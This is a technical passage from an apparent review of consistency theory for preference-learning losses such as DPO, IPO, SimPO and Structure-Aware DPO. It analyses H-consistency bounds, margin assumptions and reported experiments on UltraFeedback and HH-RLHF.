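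## Do the guarantees hold for neural networks with limited capacity?

Calibration compares a trained model with the best of all possible functions. A network's size and training limit the scores it can produce, so it may be unable to match that function. Zhong (2025) argues in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* that the classical guarantees are then not relevant. Zhong cites 2013 experiments by Long and Servedio in which some losses that fail the classical test significantly outperformed one that passes it. The alternative is to compare a model with the best one in its own class.

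### The best model in the class

Awasthi, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *H-Consistency Bounds for Surrogate Loss Minimizers*, introduced guarantees of this kind. Let $\mathcal H$ be the class of available score functions, and let $R^*(\mathcal H)$ and $R_\phi^*(\mathcal H)$ be the lowest 0-1 risk and the lowest surrogate risk within it. An H-consistency bound states that for every $s$ in $\mathcal H$

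$$R(s)-R^*(\mathcal H)+M(\mathcal H)\ \le\ \Gamma\big(R_\phi(s)-R_\phi^*(\mathcal H)+M_\phi(\mathcal H)\big),$$

where $\Gamma$ is a non-decreasing function. The extra terms are minimizability gaps. For the surrogate,

$$M_\phi(\mathcal H)=R_\phi^*(\mathcal H)-\mathbb E\Big[\inf_{s\in\mathcal H}C_\eta\big(s(x,y_1)-s(x,y_2)\big)\Big],$$

and $M(\mathcal H)$ is the same difference for the 0-1 loss. The expectation on the right picks the best member of the class separately for each pair, so the gap is the price of using one function for all pairs.

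The surrogate's minimizability gap can be positive even if the class contains every score function. In the earlier example where the squared loss reversed two of four responses, the gap is the excess risk of 0.0019 that no scores could remove. The 0-1 loss has no gap there, because the true rewards order every pair correctly. The bound therefore allows avoidable errors even after perfect training, and it guarantees the best ranking in the class only when the surrogate's gap is zero. Mehryar Mohri and Yutao Zhong show in *Mind the Gap* that the logistic loss has zero gap if preferences follow Bradley-Terry and the class contains the true reward.

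The new bounds help most when a class of models can order pairs correctly but cannot produce large outputs. Suppose each prompt has two responses, raters split 70 to 30 on every pair, and outputs cannot exceed 0.2 in absolute value. The squared loss is lowest at an output of 0.4, so the best model in the class has an excess risk of $0.2^2=0.04$ relative to all functions. The classical bound therefore allows 20 avoidable errors per hundred comparisons, although this model makes none. The H-consistency bound allows no errors, because the model has no excess risk relative to its class and the minimizability gap is zero.

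Restricting the class doesn't change how the losses compare near the optimum. *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2024) proves that $\Gamma$ grows like a square root near zero for smooth convex losses with a downward slope and positive curvature at zero, such as the logistic loss. For piecewise-linear losses such as the hinge, it grows linearly. The paper also shows that the minimizability gap is at most the approximation error, which is the lowest risk in the class minus the lowest risk over all functions.

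The constants in $\Gamma$ depend on the hypothesis class. Awasthi and colleagues derive them for linear classifiers $w\cdot z+b$ with $|b|\le B$. At $z=0$ the output is $b$, so its magnitude is at most $B$, and an excess hinge risk of $\varepsilon$ allows an excess classification error of up to $\varepsilon/\min(B,1)$. If $B=0.01$, the excess classification error can be 100 times the excess hinge risk.

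A score difference has no intercept $b$. For linear scores whose weights have length at most $W$, the difference is at most $W$ times the distance between the two responses' feature vectors. This product replaces $B$ in the factor $1/B$, so the factor grows without limit as the distance approaches zero.

### A theorem about pairs that no model can separate

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *H-Consistency Bounds for Pairwise Misranking Loss Surrogates*, concluded that no meaningful bounds exist for ranking with most classes used in practice, including linear models and neural networks. Mohri and Zhong adapted the result to language models. Their Theorem 4.3 makes three assumptions about the class:

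1. It contains the function that scores every response zero.
2. For any pair, it contains functions that order the pair either way.
3. For every $\varepsilon>0$, there is some prompt with two different responses whose scores differ by less than $\varepsilon$ under every function in the class.

They call the last property equicontinuity. By the theorem, if the H-consistency bound holds for every model in the class and every data distribution, and $\Gamma$ is non-decreasing and continuous at zero, then $\Gamma(t)\ge1$ for all $t\ge0$. Such a bound is useless because the 0-1 risk never exceeds 1.

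The proof needs only one pair. Let all the data consist of a pair $(y_1,y_2)$ that the class can barely separate, and let every rater prefer $y_2$. Some function in the class orders the pair correctly, so $R^*(\mathcal H)=0$. The zero function produces a tie, which Mohri and Zhong count as a prediction for $y_1$, so its 0-1 risk is 1. Its surrogate risk is $\phi(0)$. No function in the class can produce a margin of $\varepsilon$ or more, so for a non-increasing loss $R_\phi^*(\mathcal H)\ge\phi(\varepsilon)$. With a single pair both minimizability gaps are zero, and the bound reads

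$$1\ \le\ \Gamma\big(\phi(0)-\phi(\varepsilon)\big).$$

As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the argument of $\Gamma$ goes to zero, so $\Gamma(0)\ge1$. ∎

The rule for ties simplifies the argument but isn't essential. A function that orders the pair wrongly by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ has a surrogate risk of at most $\phi(-\varepsilon)$, and the same argument works with $\phi(-\varepsilon)-\phi(\varepsilon)$.

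For the logistic loss and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the zero function's risk is only 0.005 above the best in the class, yet it gets every label wrong. This is consistent with the classical bound of $\sqrt2$ times the square root of the excess logistic risk, because that bound measures the excess from the best of all functions, which can bring the loss on a unanimous pair to zero. Measured this way, the zero function's excess is 0.69 and the bound allows an error of $\sqrt{2\times0.69}\approx1.18$, so the classical bound guarantees nothing for this pair either.

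### Which models does the theorem cover?

In the standard definition, a class is equicontinuous at a point if all its functions change by less than $\varepsilon$ within some common distance of that point. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023) use this definition in *Ranking with Abstention* and show that it covers linear models and one-hidden-layer networks with bounded weights, as well as networks with a common limit on how fast their outputs can change. The definition in *Mind the Gap* requires only that there are pairs the class can barely separate, and doesn't mention distance. Mohri and Zhong acknowledge that it is non-standard and chose it because a weaker assumption makes a negative theorem stronger.

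If prompts and responses have a maximum length, there are finitely many pairs, and no class of functions can satisfy the theorem's assumptions. The theorem assumes that for every $\varepsilon$, some pair is closer than $\varepsilon$ under all functions in the class. With finitely many pairs, a single pair must then be closer than every $\varepsilon$, so all functions in the class tie it. This contradicts the assumption that the class can order any pair either way.

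The negative result also does not cover a model whose scores can be scaled up freely. If a function separates a pair at all, multiplying it by a large enough number makes the separation as wide as desired. Mohri and Zhong rely on this property later in *Mind the Gap*, when they describe language models as having unbounded logits. They treat the same networks as equicontinuous in the negative result and as freely scalable in the positive ones, but a class that can order every pair cannot be both.

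A weaker version of the theorem does survive. If a class can separate some pair by at most 0.01, no bound that holds for all distributions can rule out complete failure at an excess logistic risk of 0.005. What matters in practice is how many such pairs the data contain. Suppose that, except on a share $p$ of pairs, the class can produce any margin between $-K$ and $K$, with $K\le1$. Misordering one of these separable pairs raises the hinge risk by at least $K|2\eta-1|$ above the best in the class, so

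$$R(s)-R^*(\mathcal H)+M(\mathcal H)\ \le\ p+\frac{1}{K}\big(R_\phi(s)-R_\phi^*(\mathcal H)+M_\phi(\mathcal H)\big).$$

With $p=0.01$, $K=0.5$ and the last bracketed term equal to 0.01, the bound allows three avoidable errors per hundred comparisons. *Ranking with Abstention* contains a similar theorem, in which the learner skips pairs of inputs that are too close together and incurs a fixed penalty for each.

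In the same paper, Mao and colleagues trained a 34-layer image network with the exponential loss to order pairs of CIFAR-10 pictures by their class numbers. It misordered 8.33% of test pairs. When it could skip pairs closer than 0.7, the average loss was 8.25% if each skipped pair counted as 0.1 of an error, and 11.20% if each counted as 0.5. These figures imply that it skipped about 7.4% of pairs, and that without skipping it misorders about 11% of those and 8% of the rest. Close pairs were harder for this network, but its results on them were far from the theorem's worst case.

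### Building a margin into the model

Mohri and Zhong's first remedy is to exclude small score differences. Suppose that every function in the class separates every two responses by at least $\gamma$ before multiplication by $\beta$, and that for every pair some functions reach exactly $\gamma$ and $-\gamma$. For a convex non-increasing loss, their Theorem 5.1 then gives a linear bound:

$$R(s)-R^*(\mathcal H)+M(\mathcal H)\ \le\ \frac{R_\phi(s)-R_\phi^*(\mathcal H)+M_\phi(\mathcal H)}{\phi(-\beta\gamma)-\phi(\beta\gamma)}.$$

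To see why, suppose a pair has $\eta>1/2$. A function that misorders it has a margin of at most $-\beta\gamma$, so its conditional risk is at least the conditional risk at $-\beta\gamma$. The class also contains a function with margin $\beta\gamma$. Subtracting that function's conditional risk from the lower bound gives $(2\eta-1)\big(\phi(-\beta\gamma)-\phi(\beta\gamma)\big)$, so misordering the pair increases the conditional risk by at least this much.

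For the logistic loss, $\phi(-v)-\phi(v)=v$, and the factor in the bound is $1/(\beta\gamma)$. With $\beta\gamma=1$, no gaps, and an excess risk of 0.01, this bound allows at most one extra error per hundred comparisons, compared with 14 under the general square-root bound.

The assumption is hard to satisfy. A thousand responses to one prompt would need scores spread over at least $999\gamma$, and two responses of nearly equal quality could not have nearly equal scores. Mohri and Zhong also point out that if a prompt changes continuously and the model's preference between two responses flips along the way, the score difference must pass through zero. A continuous network that satisfies the assumption on a connected set of prompts can therefore never reverse its preference between two responses.

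Their Theorem 5.5 instead assumes that the data contain finitely many pairs, that raters are unanimous and consistent, and that the network can order all the pairs correctly and scale its logits freely. The logistic loss can then approach zero, and when it is close enough, the model makes no errors. A direct argument gives a sufficient threshold. A misordered pair has a loss of at least $\log 2$, so if the rarest pair has probability $q$, an expected loss below $q\log 2$ leaves no pair misordered. More generally, the share of misordered comparisons is at most the loss divided by $\log 2$, so at a loss of 0.007, at most about 1% are misordered. This guarantee covers only pairs in the data. It also doesn't apply when raters disagree, because the loss then can't approach zero.

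### Building a margin into the loss

Since few networks can satisfy a hard margin, Mohri and Zhong put it into the loss instead and minimize $\phi(m-\gamma)$, with $\gamma$ now on the scale of the reward margin. This makes the loss larger until the preferred response leads by a sufficient amount. SimPO's target margin is the logistic case with a fixed $\gamma$, although SimPO also drops the reference policy. Writing $\phi_\gamma(m)=\phi(m-\gamma)$, their Theorem 6.2 states that

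$$R(s)-R^*(\mathcal H)+M(\mathcal H)\le\frac{R_{\phi_\gamma}(s)-R^*_{\phi_\gamma}(\mathcal H)+M_{\phi_\gamma}(\mathcal H)}{\phi(-\gamma)}+A_\gamma(\mathcal H).$$

The last term is the margin approximation gap. It equals the lowest conditional risk of the shifted loss that the class can reach on each pair, averaged over pairs and divided by $\phi(-\gamma)$, minus the corresponding average for the 0-1 loss.

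Much of this formula cancels. The terms for the best shifted risk in the class appear once with a minus sign and once, inside $A_\gamma$, with a plus sign. The 0-1 terms are the same on both sides. What remains is

$$R(s)\ \le\ \frac{R_{\phi_\gamma}(s)}{\phi(-\gamma)},$$

which holds because every misordered pair has a shifted loss of at least $\phi(-\gamma)$. The inequality is correct, and Mohri and Zhong show that no smaller constant than $1/\phi(-\gamma)$ works in general. But it is equally true at $\gamma=0$ for any loss with $\phi(0)>0$, so it doesn't support their conclusion that a margin is necessary for consistency.

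The shift also doesn't remove the one-pair counterexample. If no function can separate the pair by more than $\varepsilon$, the approximation gap is at least $\phi(\varepsilon-\gamma)/\phi(-\gamma)$, which approaches 1 as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, so the bound is again useless. With the logistic loss and $\varepsilon=0.01$, a shift of $\gamma=1$ raises the zero function's excess risk from 0.0050 to 0.0073. Even a very large $\gamma$ would only about double the unshifted value, because the slope of the logistic loss is −1/2 at zero and never steeper than −1.

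The margin also has a drawback, which is that the shifted logistic loss no longer recovers Bradley-Terry rewards. By our own calculation, for a pair with $\eta=0.75$ and $\gamma=1$, the output that minimizes the expected loss is about 1.78, while the true reward gap is $\log3\approx1.10$. A policy trained this way shifts the odds between the two responses as if 86% of raters preferred the first, when only 75% do.

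Mohri and Zhong claim a more general equivalence with RLHF by giving each loss its own model of raters. Their Definition 8.2 says that a response with a reward lead of $u$ wins with probability $e^{-\phi(u)}$. For the logistic loss this is $\sigma(u)$, the Bradley-Terry model. For most other losses, the two responses' win probabilities don't add up to one. If two responses are equally good, the hinge, squared and exponential losses each give both responses a win probability of $e^{-1}\approx0.37$, for a total of 0.74. The logistic loss shifted by $\gamma=1$ gives 0.27 each. The definition works only for losses that are the negative logarithm of a symmetric distribution function, such as the logistic loss and Thurstone's $-\log\Phi$.

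The theorems for non-increasing losses don't cover IPO as stated, because its squared loss rises again beyond a margin of 1. The main arguments still carry over. The counterexample only uses margins close to zero, where the squared loss is decreasing. With a hard margin of $\beta\gamma$, misordering a pair raises its surrogate risk by at least $4\beta\gamma|2\eta-1|$, the same value the formula in Theorem 5.1 would give. Mohri and Zhong suggest that IPO is robust because it "inherently enforces the separation gap" that consistency requires. But IPO pulls margins toward its target of 1 from both sides rather than enforcing a minimum, and a class that can't reach the target fails on the counterexample just as it does with DPO.

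### Do steeper losses suit limited models?

If a model's score differences can't exceed $K$, it can't satisfy a margin larger than $K$ on any pair. To compare losses in this situation, Mohri and Zhong define the margin-capacity profile

$$\rho=\frac{\phi(K-\gamma)}{\phi(-\gamma)},$$

which is what the bound on the error comes to when raters are unanimous and the model orders every pair correctly with the largest margin it can produce. The true error is then zero, so a smaller profile means a tighter bound. For the polynomial hinge $\max(0,1-m)^k$ and $\gamma>K$,

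$$\rho=\Big(1-\frac{K}{1+\gamma}\Big)^k.$$

A higher power gives a smaller profile, so they rank the cubic hinge above the squared hinge and IPO, and rank those two above DPO's logistic loss.

The ranking depends on the raters being unanimous. The last column of the table shows the approximation gap, calculated for this report, when the model has unlimited capacity but only 75% of raters agree.

| Loss | Profile at $K=1$, $\gamma=2$, unanimous raters | Approximation gap at $\gamma=2$, $\eta=0.75$, unlimited capacity |
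|---|---|---|
| Cubic hinge | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Squared hinge | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Logistic | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| Hinge | 0.67 | 0.25 |

The order is exactly reversed. For the three hinges, the last column is the same at every $\gamma$. With $t=u/(1+\gamma)$, the gap is the minimum over $t$ of

$$0.75\max(0,1-t)^k+0.25\max(0,1+t)^k,$$

minus the unavoidable error of 0.25. The minimum is 0.5 for $k=1$, 0.75 for $k=2$ and 0.80 for $k=3$. Steep losses do worse because they penalize the 25% of labels that go the other way so heavily.

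Both columns measure how loose a bound is. With unlimited capacity, all four losses order the 75% pair correctly at their optimum, although their gaps range from 0.25 to 0.55. Ranking the losses by profile or gap therefore does not by itself show which loss is better.

The profile also gives no reason to choose a large margin, because for fixed $K$ it increases toward 1 as $\gamma$ grows, whatever the power $k$. For example, the cubic hinge with $K=1$ has a profile of 0.13 at $\gamma=1$, 0.30 at $\gamma=2$ and 0.75 at $\gamma=10$. Mohri and Zhong's formula gives a limit of 1 for both polynomial hinges and bounded losses, although they write that the profile decays to zero for polynomial hinges and contrast this with bounded losses.

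A moderate margin can still tighten the bound if training is imperfect. Suppose that raters are unanimous, $K=5$, and training leaves the shifted logistic risk 0.05 above its minimum in the class. The bound on the error is 0.082 without a margin, 0.046 at $\gamma=2$ and 0.058 at $\gamma=3$. This comparison assumes that the excess risk stays at 0.05 when $\gamma$ changes, which may not happen in practice.

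Steep losses are also more sensitive to wrong labels. At a margin of −5, the slope of the cubic hinge is −108 and that of the logistic loss is −0.99. With the cubic hinge, one mislabeled pair can therefore outweigh a hundred others, whereas bounded losses tolerate noise by limiting the influence of each pair.

### Margins that depend on the pair

A fixed margin demands the same separation between two paraphrases as between a good answer and a bad one. Mohri and Zhong's method, Structure-Aware DPO (SA-DPO), scales the margin with a distance $\Delta$ between the responses and minimizes

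$$-\log\sigma\big(m-\tau\,\Delta(y_w,y_l)\big).$$

In their main experiments, $\Delta$ is one minus the cosine similarity of the responses' embeddings. They also suggest using edit distance for code, or the difference between the scores a teacher reward model assigns to the responses.

The guarantee for SA-DPO, Theorem 6.6, applies to a version of the loss that divides each pair's term by $\phi(-\tau\Delta)$. The objective above omits these weights, but since $\phi(-\tau\Delta)\ge\log2$, dividing it by $\log 2$ still gives a bound on the ranking error, though a looser one. The method also assumes that similar responses are similar in quality. Two solutions to an arithmetic problem may differ only in the last digit, and the pair then gets the smallest margin even though the preference is very clear. Conversely, two pairs on which raters split in the same proportion get different reward gaps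 if the responses in one pair differ more in wording. With $\eta=0.75$, the best output is 1.10 for near-duplicates and 1.54 for a pair with a margin of 0.7.

Mohri and Zhong first tested the method on 100 synthetic pairs of nearly identical responses, using Llama-3-8B and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains only a small set of added weights. DPO stopped at a loss of 0.170 with an average margin of about 1.7, while SA-DPO reached 0.003 with a margin of about 6.3. Their explanation, that DPO forces a margin on synonyms while SA-DPO relaxes it, doesn't fit the losses or the results. Plain DPO has no target margin to relax, and subtracting $\tau\Delta$ can only raise the loss at a given $m$. SA-DPO also separated the synonyms much more than DPO did, so something else in the training must explain the difference.

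A second experiment compared three losses on the Anthropic HH-RLHF dialogues, with $\gamma=1$ and rank-8 LoRA to limit capacity. After 550 steps, ranking accuracy averaged over five runs was 71.6% for DPO, 94.5% for IPO and 99.7% for the cubic hinge. The paper doesn't state whether these are training or held-out pairs. An accuracy of 99.7% on fresh human labels would require raters to agree almost always, so the figures probably reflect how fast each loss fits its training pairs. The cubic hinge would have an advantage in speed because its slope at the start of training, where $m=0$ and the shifted argument is −1, is −12, compared with −0.73 for the logistic loss, although some optimizers compensate for such differences in scale. It is also unclear whether fitting 99.7% of noisy labels is desirable.

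In the more realistic tests, Mohri and Zhong trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback for 1,200 steps and evaluated it on held-out pairs. They split the held-out pairs at the median semantic distance into distinct and ambiguous halves, and also reported results for a hard subset, the most ambiguous 20%. SimPO used $\gamma=0.7$, chosen on validation data, and SA-DPO used $\tau\approx3.4$, which gives the same margin on average.

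| Test pairs | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct | 76.6% | 78.0% | 79.0% |
| Ambiguous | 71.6% | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| Hard subset | 59.0% | 65.0% | 70.0% |

Averaged over the two halves, SA-DPO is about two points ahead of DPO and one ahead of SimPO. Oddly, its large gain on the hard subset implies that it does no better than DPO on the other ambiguous pairs. If the hard subset is a fifth of all test pairs and lies within the ambiguous half, the accuracies on the rest of that half must be about 80% for DPO and 76% for SA-DPO. If it is a fifth of the ambiguous half, they are 75% and 74%.

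Results on a second dataset, Argilla DPO-Mix-7k, were similar. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, SA-DPO reached 79.8% on distinct pairs and 74.6% on ambiguous ones, compared with 77.4% and 72.7% for DPO and 78.7% and 73.3% for SimPO. A ranking model also compared the Qwen models' answers to 200 prompts and ranked SA-DPO's above DPO's 58.5% of the time (95% confidence interval about 52% to 65%). These experiments give some evidence that margins help, and weaker evidence that adapting them to the pair helps further. They don't test the theorem about equicontinuous classes, because none of them measures how far a model could have separated the pairs it got wrong.

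### Low accuracy after preference training

In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found that methods such as DPO improve preference accuracy only modestly. Theorem 4.3 may explain this, but the reference model can also cause it. In the earlier example, the reference model favors the worse response nine to one. If accuracy means that the preferred response is the more probable one, the DPO optimum at $\beta=1$ gets that pair wrong even though the loss works as intended and the model has enough capacity.

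Later accuracy figures are higher, but they don't show that the problem has gone away. The DPO models in *Mind the Gap* order about 74% of UltraFeedback test pairs correctly. However, UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4's ratings, and accuracy based on score differences can be much higher than accuracy based on the probabilities themselves.

According to Wills and colleagues, Gopalan and colleagues (2026) show that when the policy class is restricted, DPO's implicit reward may be unable to represent the true reward, even if preferences follow Bradley-Terry. In an example constructed for this report, three responses have true rewards $a=2$, $c=1$ and $b=0$, the reference policy is uniform, and $\beta=1$. The policy has a single parameter $w$, which gives $a$, $c$ and $b$ scores of $w$, $2w$ and 0. It can therefore only rank them $c,a,b$ or $b,a,c$, and both orders are wrong. Of the comparisons,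 80% are between $a$ and $c$ and 20% are between $a$ and $b$.

With unlimited data, the DPO loss is lowest at $w\approx-0.44$. The policy then gives $a$, $b$ and $c$ probabilities of 0.31, 0.49 and 0.20, and the expected reward falls from 1 under the reference policy to 0.83. RLHF with the true reward and the same restricted policy class would give $w\approx0.33$ and raise the expected reward to 1.09. RLHF can't lower the expected reward below the reference policy's, because the class contains the reference policy, whose KL penalty is zero.

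DPO does not violate H-consistency here. A negative $w$ misorders only the rarer comparison, which causes 15 avoidable errors per hundred, while a positive $w$ misorders the common one and causes 37. DPO therefore finds the best ranking its class allows on these data, but the resulting policy is worse than the one it started from.
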